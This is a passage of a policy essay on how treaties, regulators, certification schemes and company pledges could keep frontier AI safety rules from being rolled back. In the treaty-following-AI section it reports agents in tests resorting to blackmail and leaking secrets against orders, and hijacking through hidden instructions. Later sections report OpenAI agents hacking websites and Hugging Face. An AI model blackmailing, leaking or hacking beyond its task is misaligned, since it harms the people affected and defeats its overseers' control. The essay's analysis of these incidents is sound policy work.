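| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 6 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 40 years | Difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which inspectors might not find, could pass the 10^24 limit in under two weeks. But Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, and a cheat who wanted a much larger model would need either years or a cluster big enough to attract attention. Their timetable is less reassuring, because the treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, while an appendix allows two years to find the smallest.

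New training methods are much harder to track than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to a third every year, so the limit would weaken each year even if no government changed it. At that rate, after three years, training a model as capable as GPT-4 would take about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is below the limit, and 1,000 chips could do it in nine days.

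For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues say that research bans are normally a bad idea but that they see no alternative. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could monitor many of the most important researchers. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

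### Objections to the halt

Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer to stop development, because nobody can reliably predict at what point a model becomes dangerous. They add that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as what they train, and by then there would be more chips to find.

Others fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools of repression. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse it, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. They mainly reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That will persuade only readers who think someone may soon build superintelligence and be able to control it, since anyone else will see the surveillance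 as a certain harm with a doubtful benefit.

A third group thinks the draft is too mild because it leaves the chips intact. A government that openly broke the agreement could start training quickly, whereas it might need a decade to rebuild if all the chips and chip factories were gone. Scher and colleagues say they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would be enough, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. The objection is still serious, because a government that expelled the inspectors and restored fast connections to 100,000 chips could match GPT-4's training run in about two days, long before sanctions had any effect. The shut-off switches would deal with this better than the draft's penalties.

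### A pause that depends on a finding

In March 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a milder treaty, under which frontier development could continue unless official testers found it too dangerous. The main role would go to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would choose a computation threshold and revise it over time. Once a model passed the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would examine it during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure that development paused.

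A later government could easily escape this treaty. Its listed provisions include no penalty or withdrawal procedure, and each state must enforce a pause on its own companies. The institutes that act as judges are also government bodies, so a government could replace its institute's director or cut its budget without repealing any law or openly breaking the treaty.

Foreign institutes would be a weak check. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Marta Ziosi and others, who point out that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. The other institutes would have to accept its results, so a developer would face its strictest examination from the institute its own government controls.

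Testing is also open to pressure. The UK's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, in an essay that Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove a model dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers beyond doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a biological weapon. Until such tests exist, an institute that wants to avoid a confrontation can call a worrying result inconclusive.

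Much then depends on the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. When the evidence is unclear, the first standard would stop development and the second would let it continue, so companies would naturally argue for the second.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil proposed a UN treaty in 2023 that would put the burden of proof on the developer. Its threshold was 10^21 operations, half of Belfield's figure for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Member states would review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year, and an international organisation would monitor and enforce the treaty. Only a multinational consortium could develop models above 10^24 operations. The criticism of this plan is that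 developers cannot supply the proof. Ideally they would have to show they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil admit nobody can do this yet and suggest broader risk assessments in the meantime. Scholefield and colleagues would also apply the same rules to an international laboratory as to everyone else.

The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas would start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. A framework convention is easier to sign than a detailed treaty, but until the protocols exist, a government can weaken almost any specific rule without violating the convention. Villalobos and Maas therefore suggest that negotiators name the planned protocols from the start, set dates for negotiating them, and decide how compliance will be checked.

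### Trade and chips as the penalty

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries rather than companies. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the organisation would check whether each country met international standards. Firms in each country would need a licence to train models above a threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 operations. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve unlicensed firms. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

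A government that repealed its frontier rules would lose its certificate, and its companies would lose customers in every certified country. The penalty falls on the firms that would otherwise lobby for repeal, and it does not depend on anyone's willingness to use force. Trager and colleagues note that governments could create this system without a formal treaty, much as regulators already rely on technical standards from international bodies.

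The penalty would be weakest against the countries that matter most. A small country that lost its certificate would see its companies cut off from most of the world market, but if the United States lost its certificate, all other countries would have to give up American AI products, and their businesses would soon ask for exceptions. As with any minimum standard, a country with stricter rules could also weaken them to the certified level without losing its certificate.

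In Belfield's plan, a country without a certificate would lose its chip imports instead. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set the standards and check compliance. Belfield notes that Trager's organisation would judge whole jurisdictions, while the International AI Agency would monitor particular firms and data centres and might inspect them itself. A regulator that had stopped enforcing the law would find this harder to hide from Belfield's agency than from one that mainly reviewed national rules.

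A ban on chip imports would take effect slowly, because a country could keep using the chips it already owned. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last only a few years, so the damage would grow steadily, but a politician facing an election next year might accept it. The ban would also be hard to use against the countries that supply the chips. To cut off the United States, foreign manufacturers would have to stop delivering chips that American companies designed. China has begun to build its own supply chain. The plan therefore protects best against rollback in countries that develop AI with imported chips.

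One of critics' three main objections to an atomic agency for AI is that governments do not agree on the danger of AI, whereas they did agree on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield replies that the leading states already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply evidence where they still disagree. This reply is only partly convincing, since test results can also be disputed.

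Another objection is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield concedes this for the finished model but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. His answer doesn't help once someone has copied a finished model, and it holds only while better models require more computation. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed.

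Belfield says most assessments credit the IAEA with building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations, although some critics consider it a failure. He adds that its rules at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 countries now belong to it. He hopes an AI agency could grow in the same way from cooperation between national safety institutes. Such an agency would offer little protection in its early years against a government that decided to weaken its safety rules.

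### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another idea is to build treaty commitments into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own after a person gives them a goal. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that a state design its agents to obey their users except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to attack another country's power grid if the treaty prohibited the attack.

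The main attraction is that inspections might be less intrusive. Governments often reject arms control because inspectors could learn military secrets. If each side could confirm that the other's agents could not break the treaty, neither would have to watch everything those agents did. The article also presents the design as a way to make promises last, such as a leading AI country's promise to share the technology's benefits with others later.

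The promise lasts only as long as the restriction does. A state that trains and runs its own agents could presumably retrain them, replace them with unrestricted ones or give their work to people. To prevent this, other countries would need continuing access to the agents or control over the chips they run on, which would bring back much of the intrusion the design is supposed to avoid. Outsiders might also disable the restriction. The article lists several ways to hijack an agent, including hidden instructions in the material it reads. In tests of leading models, some agents resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets even after direct orders not to.

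Even a restriction that nobody could remove would do little to preserve a frontier safety rule. The proposal covers only agents used by states, not private companies. It would restrict a government's software, but legislators or ministers usually decide whether to roll back a rule. At most, the restriction might stop an agency's AI agents from helping it skip an inspection that the treaty required.

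### Rivals abroad and lobbies at home

| Proposal | Threshold | Who verifies | Penalty | Withdrawal notice | Protection against domestic repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Ban above 10^24; approval needed above 10^22 | US and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, intelligence services | Sanctions, sabotage, military action | 12 months, with loss of large chip clusters | Strong for training limits, weaker for research |
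| Conditional treaty | Set by safety institutes | Safety institutes and private auditors | None listed | None listed | Weak, since governments control the institutes |
| Certification of countries | 10^24 | International certifying body | Loss of trade in AI products | No formal treaty needed | Strong where companies depend on exports |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | About 10^26, rising over time | International agency | Loss of chip imports | Three months in the nuclear treaty it is modelled on | Strong for chip importers, weak for chip producers |
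| Treaty-following AI | None | States, by checking the agents | None; the agent refuses | That of the treaty it follows | Very little |

Most of these proposals address rivalry between states. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and their draft is meant to assure each side that the other has stopped too. Scholefield and colleagues argue that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. An agreement that removed the fear of falling behind would take away one of the industry's best arguments for weaker rules. But companies would still save money and time if their government dropped a rule, even if every foreign rival remained bound by it.

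None of the proposals includes a non-regression clause like those in some trade agreements. Those that guard against domestic lobbying do so mostly because the penalty would fall on the companies. The clearest examples are the withdrawal clause of the MIRI draft and the two certification plans, under which developers would lose their chips or their foreign customers if the rules were rolled back.

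Belfield adds that companies might also support common rules because they do not want to repeat similar tests for a dozen governments. That interest could help keep an agreement in place, but a weak common standard would satisfy it as well as a strict one. The threat of lost exports would restrain a developer with large sales abroad, but a company that sold mainly to its own government could still gain from a rollback.

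## The case for keeping AI rules easy to change

Treaty advocates mostly see later changes to safety rules as a danger. Their critics reply that governments know too little about AI to write lasting rules, and that a treaty could do harm even if every signatory meant well.

### How a threshold ages

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She calls compute thresholds written into law "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes both passages.

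The European threshold of 10^25 operations dates from 2023, when few models had reached it. By about mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it and another 22 that were probably below it but that the group could not rule out. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. A rule meant for a few exceptional models would then cover a large part of the industry.

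The same threshold can also be too high. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described both problems in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, saying that many models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less computation.

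Whether regulators should raise or lower a training-compute threshold depends on what the rule is for, so more knowledge alone can't settle the question. At the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A regulator worried about a particular ability, such as helping a beginner make a weapon, should therefore have lowered the threshold about 27-fold, while one that wanted to supervise only the few leading developers should have raised it.

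Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. Ansari compared the AI Act with a US executive order, since revoked, and an emerging British code, and found that none attached duties to computation used after training. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a law could cover all models above 10^26 operations, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from long reasoning. He added that many of these methods stopped helping beyond a certain point.

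The case for keeping rules easy to change is stronger for numerical thresholds than for duties. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, European lawmakers first built the AI Act around the context in which people use a system, and added computation thresholds after general-purpose models such as ChatGPT appeared. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities can still apply when training methods change, although the tests will need replacing.

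### The right to reverse a decision

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objects to international rules on grounds of self-government. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance must address the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". He added, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He sees international efforts as either symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination.

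Kratsios was defending nations against outside control, but a similar argument applies to a legislature bound by its predecessors. Lawmakers elected in 2030 will represent their voters just as well as those elected in 2024 did, and they will know more about AI. If a treaty stops them from changing a rule, earlier voters have in effect overruled the people who now live under it.

Some rollbacks are also corrections. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists experience with applying the AI Act among European lawmakers' reasons for amending it in 2026. The amendments also made the law stricter by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026)). A treaty that froze the Act's text would have prevented both this ban and the postponement of some of the Act's requirements.

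Treaty supporters can answer that elected legislatures normally approve treaties too, and that a withdrawal clause lets a later government leave. This is a good answer for a treaty with three months' notice and few penalties, but a much weaker one for the MIRI draft, under which a country that left would lose its large chip clusters.

Kratsios himself sees some value in commitment. In the same speech, he said that regulatory certainty would assure companies that "tomorrow's rules will be common-sense developments of today's". People who rely on a safety rule could reasonably ask for the same assurance.

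### Rivals that break their promises

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an essay for the national-security site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that binding limits would hurt the United States most because it leads in AI. They say that countries cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. To catch them, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and company code, which McBride and Thierer think governments and developers would be very unlikely to grant. They support talking to other countries about safety but think it would be "foolish" for the United States to restrict itself, because rivals would use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

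President Donald Trump takes a similar position. In November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he has repeatedly warned that global governance could hold the country back in its race with China. Even so, his treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA notes that no written statement from their talks includes this.

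McBride and Thierer probably overstate how hard it would be to inspect compliance with limits on training, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without reading any code. Their objection is stronger for models already in use. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on such models. Companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of them, but he judged none adequate against a capable state that wanted to evade it. If long reasoning makes training thresholds less useful, governments may have to regulate models in use, where they are least able to check one another.

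The essay also plays down the dangers that would justify a treaty, calling AI unlikely to create new threats from biological or other weapons. It appeared in January 2025, before an incident mentioned in Hürriyet Daily News in which OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. Such incidents strengthen the case for safety rules but give no more reason to trust rivals.

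How much a country loses to a rival that cheats on an agreement depends on how quickly it detects the cheating and how soon it can respond. A short notice period for withdrawal and mild penalties for leaving would limit the loss, but they would also make it easier for a government to leave the agreement because its own companies asked it to.

### Treaties that preserve weak rules

McBride and Thierer also fear that authoritarian governments might use a treaty to weaken shared norms, as they believe Russia and China have done with rules for the internet. They ask who would decide what "safe" means, given that people disagree about it even within one country.

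Even people who want much stricter rules than McBride and Thierer have reason to share this worry, because requiring unanimous consent for amendments makes weak limits as hard to change as strong ones. Suppose negotiators had agreed in 2023 to regulate only training runs above 10^25 operations. A government that later wanted the treaty to cover long reasoning as well would need every other party's consent. Any country that benefited from the gap could refuse, and its companies would have good reason to encourage it to do so.

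How far an international agreement blocks stronger national rules depends on its form. If it sets a minimum standard, companies could argue against stricter rules by saying that the whole world had already agreed on what was safe enough. If it sets an exact common standard, it would rule out stricter national rules altogether. A promise to accept other countries' test results could do the same if it required a government to allow a model that its own institute would have failed. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, raises the same problem within the United States because it would preempt state laws.

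### What a stricter promise costs

In an invented example, a government has promised to keep a frontier safety rule. Repealing the rule harms the public by 4 if the rule still works and benefits the public by 3 if it is out of date. Companies want repeal in both cases, and their support is worth 6 to the government in an ordinary year and 15 in a boom. The government adds the value of the companies' support to the public's gain or loss and repeals the rule if the total is greater than the penalty for breaking its promise.

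| Government's gain from repeal, before any penalty | Ordinary year | Boom year |
|---|---|---|
| Rule still works | 2 | 11 |
| Rule is out of date | 9 | 18 |

With a penalty of 5, the government keeps a working rule and drops an outdated one in ordinary years, as it should, but in a boom it would accept the penalty and repeal a working rule. A penalty of 12 prevents this, but then the government also keeps an outdated rule in ordinary years. No single penalty works in all four cases, because it would have to be both above 11 and below 9.

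Whether a mild or a severe penalty is better depends on how fast the rule goes out of date. Suppose one year in ten is a boom, and treat each year separately. If the rule is out of date a quarter of the time, the public loses an average of 0.30 a year under the mild penalty and 0.68 under the severe one. If it is out of date only a twentieth of the time, the public loses 0.38 under the mild penalty and 0.14 under the severe one. On this reasoning, a government should bind itself tightly to the parts of a rule that age slowly, such as a duty to report incidents, and loosely to those that age fast, such as a computation threshold.

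An escape clause could avoid the choice if a reliable outside body certified when a rule had gone out of date. Governments could then set the penalty at 12 and waive it in those cases. But in a boom year, a government would gain 11 from a false certificate for a working rule, and companies would lobby the certifying body instead of lobbying for repeal.

Measurable conditions reduce this risk, which is how Buzard explains the WTO's practice. They are harder to write for AI, because the best reasons to relax a rule may be a new training method or a rival's secret project. A clause that let a country suspend its limits when a rival cheated would partly meet McBride and Thierer's objection, but would also reward companies for exaggerating what the rival had done. Negotiators could limit every suspension to a year. That would make a false certificate less useful, but would also give only a year's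 relief from a rule that had really failed.

### Fixed duties and adjustable numbers

The AI Act already separates its duties from its numerical thresholds. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It must first consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can revoke its power at any time (ai-act-law.eu). Either can also extend the usual three-month objection period by three months (Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act). A treaty could similarly put the duty to test models in its main text and the thresholds in a technical annex.

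This design should answer the objection from ignorance, and it partly answers the democratic objection because elected bodies keep a veto. In Europe, however, the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, despite the power to adjust it. That April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He saw a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable for companies.

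An adjustable threshold also attracts lobbying. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts also supported revising it, so it can be hard to tell industry pressure from expert advice. A threshold of 10^27 would have excluded every model with a figure in Epoch AI's 2025 list, even with the duties unchanged. A treaty with an annex would therefore need to limit how far the threshold in the annex could move, and it would still not restrain a rival that ignored the treaty.

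A formula, rather than officials, could adjust the threshold. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 models a year. Nobody would have to decide when to raise it, so companies would have little to lobby for once the formula was in place. But the formula would keep the number of covered models steady regardless of how dangerous the models were. As the largest runs grew, the threshold would rise, and new models with abilities that had once caused concern would no longer be covered.

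### Reviews, one-way changes and expert alerts

Scheduled reviews give each new legislature a chance to reconsider the rules, which is the best answer to the democratic objection. They also let countries strengthen a weak rule, though a country that likes the weak rule can still refuse. The Commission's power to change the threshold, for instance, runs for five years from August 2024 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*). If the computation needed for an ability falls to a third each year, it falls about 240-fold in five years, so technical details need review much more often than every five years. Scheduled reviews also have a drawback, because companies know when they are coming and can concentrate their lobbying then.

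Another option is to allow only changes that make the rules stricter. This would guard against lobbying to weaken them and leave room to strengthen rules that began too weak. But a legislature could not loosen a rule that turned out to be too strict. It would also make the strategic problem worse, because a country that caught a rival cheating could not loosen its own limits in response.

It can also be hard to say whether a change makes the rules stricter. If the European Union replaced its threshold with Ord's two thresholds, it would exempt some models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations and cover smaller ones trained for long reasoning. A ban on loosening any single requirement would block that change even if it made people safer overall.

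The 2026 amendments to the AI Act take a more flexible approach to AI in certain products. The Commission may limit a requirement only where other EU law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). This allows one rule to replace another, but someone has to judge whether the two are equivalent, and companies can lobby over that judgment. The condition also restrains only the Commission, not the legislature, which postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in the same regulation.

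Expert-triggered updates most directly answer the objection from ignorance. Under Article 51, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, and the Commission can then place it in the top class because of its abilities or impact. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) has published six outside studies to help with such classifications. This procedure could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's without a new threshold, and it lets officials extend a rule that began too narrow. But the panel can only issue alerts, and a Commission under pressure could decline to act on them. Letting the experts make the final decision would reduce that risk but strengthen the democratic objection, since voters cannot remove them. In a treaty between rivals, governments would also argue over who appointed the experts, and each would suspect findings that slowed its own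 companies.

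## The case for committing without a treaty

A government can make its own frontier safety rules harder to undo without waiting for other countries. Grossman thinks this would be easier than negotiating a new treaty. Companies can also try to bind themselves. All of these commitments can be broken, but a rule that takes two years and a public fight to repeal is better protected than one that depends on a treaty no country has signed.

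### Making repeal harder at home

The most familiar way to commit without a treaty is to create an independent regulator, modelled on a central bank. Ministers cannot waive a test for a favoured company if they cannot give the regulator orders or dismiss its head over a policy disagreement. If the regulator also has its own income, such as a fee on developers, the legislature cannot quietly weaken it by cutting its funding in the annual budget.

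As with a central bank, this protection is only as strong as the law behind it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created by Congress in 2010, is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in 2025 Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half. An AI regulator funded by fees from five to ten companies would have a further weakness, because it would lose much of its income if one of them moved abroad.

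Courts can help when a regulator stops doing its job. Citizen suits let a private person sue a company that breaks a legal duty, or an agency that fails to carry out one of its own. The US Clean Air Act has allowed them since 1970. They guard against non-enforcement, the easiest form of rollback, because people can still sue after a government cuts the regulator's staff. They work best for definite duties. A judge can easily tell whether a developer published a test report on time, but not whether its tests were good enough.

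A legislature can repeal the right to sue, and courts can narrow it. US federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard for someone whose complaint is a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. Suits are easier after harm has occurred. OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that an advocacy group and a law firm brought the case under a computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Such a suit can punish carelessness, but it does not keep a testing rule in force.

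A legislature can also make repeal harder by requiring a two-thirds vote or a delay. A higher majority means that companies have to win over more legislators. A delay makes repeal less valuable to them as a favour. If repeal takes effect only after the next election, the government cannot deliver it in time to be rewarded, and its successor may cancel it. The lobbies in Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare's model pay for protection over the next few years but not in the distant future, so they would offer little for a repeal that took effect three years later. The drawback is that an outdated rule would also stay in force for those three years.

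In many countries an ordinary law cannot bind a later legislature, so a simple majority can repeal the two-thirds requirement before weakening the rules. In Britain, a 2011 law required two thirds of the House of Commons to approve most early elections, but in 2019 Parliament bypassed it by passing a short act for a single election by simple majority. Only a constitution would reliably prevent this, and few governments could add testing duties for AI models to one.

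The US Senate already has a hurdle of this type, because most bills need 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. That would protect a federal frontier law from repeal, but it makes such a law hard to pass. If the law expired after three years, as the duties in the June draft would, opponents could use the same hurdle to block its renewal. Some budget bills are also exempt from the 60-vote rule, and Congress used one to cut the consumer bureau's funding.

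### When developers gain from a rule

All these devices rest on the assumption that companies will want the rule gone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe conditions under which companies would want to keep it. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer builds the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise that level further.

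In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation the developer adds 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875. The table uses the same formulas.

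| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.49 lowers safety, even though the companies were already reaching 0.5. Because the specialist must bring the product up to 0.49 whatever happens, the developer adds no safety, and the specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone lowers safety, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor with this effect exists for every split in which both companies get a share.

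The last row shows the opposite result, with both companies earning more than they would without regulation and safety doubling. They could not reach this outcome through a private understanding, because once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. The developer would foresee this and add less. The floor works as a commitment device between the two companies, and Laufer and colleagues conclude that rational developers would seek such regulation.

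The same numbers show why the specialist might later lobby for rollback. Once the developer has built a model with safety of 0.5, repealing the specialist's floor moves the companies from the last row to the third and raises the specialist's earnings from 0.25 to 0.3125. The developer would object, so at least one company would defend the law. Both would resist a floor much higher than 1, because their joint earnings peak at 1. If they shared the work equally, they would still prefer a floor of up to 1.5 to no regulation, but they would rather have it cut back to 1.

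The model leaves out rival developers, lobbying and repeal, and it assumes that the regulator always enforces its floors. It also assumes that safer products bring in more revenue. Customers may well pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but they have less reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same AI system to make a weapon. Frontier safety rules are mostly about this second kind of harm.

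### Promises that companies make themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carry no penalty for breaking them. Each company promised to publish a framework defining which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Many companies kept the first promise, to publish a framework. Wildeford's essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, from the Paris summit of February 2025, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. But publishing a framework takes little sacrifice, and keeping the promise to stop would take far more.

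Wildeford gives two reasons to value such pledges anyway. Governments can turn them into law once companies have shown they are workable, as happened in aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis of federal rules. Pledges can also matter in court before any new law exists. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do, so a precaution most developers have adopted can become the standard for all of them. A company that dropped the precaution alone would then face a greater legal risk, though a plaintiff would have a weaker case if every company dropped it.

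Wildeford objects that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. In 2018, after employee protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, under which the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate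 safeguards.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

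Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay, which depends on its competitors and applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. The policy requires no delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the situation that worries safety advocates most.

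The company's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial did not settle this, partly because newer models had appeared by the time it finished. The company also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and said that some safeguards were impossible for any company to achieve alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest level of security against model theft "currently not possible".

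These reasons may all be sincere, but a company under commercial pressure would give the same ones. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company is free to pause, and that freedom does not discourage it from continuing.

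Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to make the change. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. But the policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version and record what has changed, so critics could see at once what it had given up. The company now also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which gives outsiders more to criticise.

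A company's promise can be useful even if it does not last, provided legislators copy it in time. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its older policy, and that such policies helped inform the laws in California and New York and the European code of practice. Those laws require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and they stayed in place when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

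### The White House accord

Seven months later, President Trump and six companies signed the White House pledge of 29 September 2026, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four points at length:

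- Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees repairs.

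The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law, but that they would carry them out in any case.

The accord states no penalty. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably hire another.

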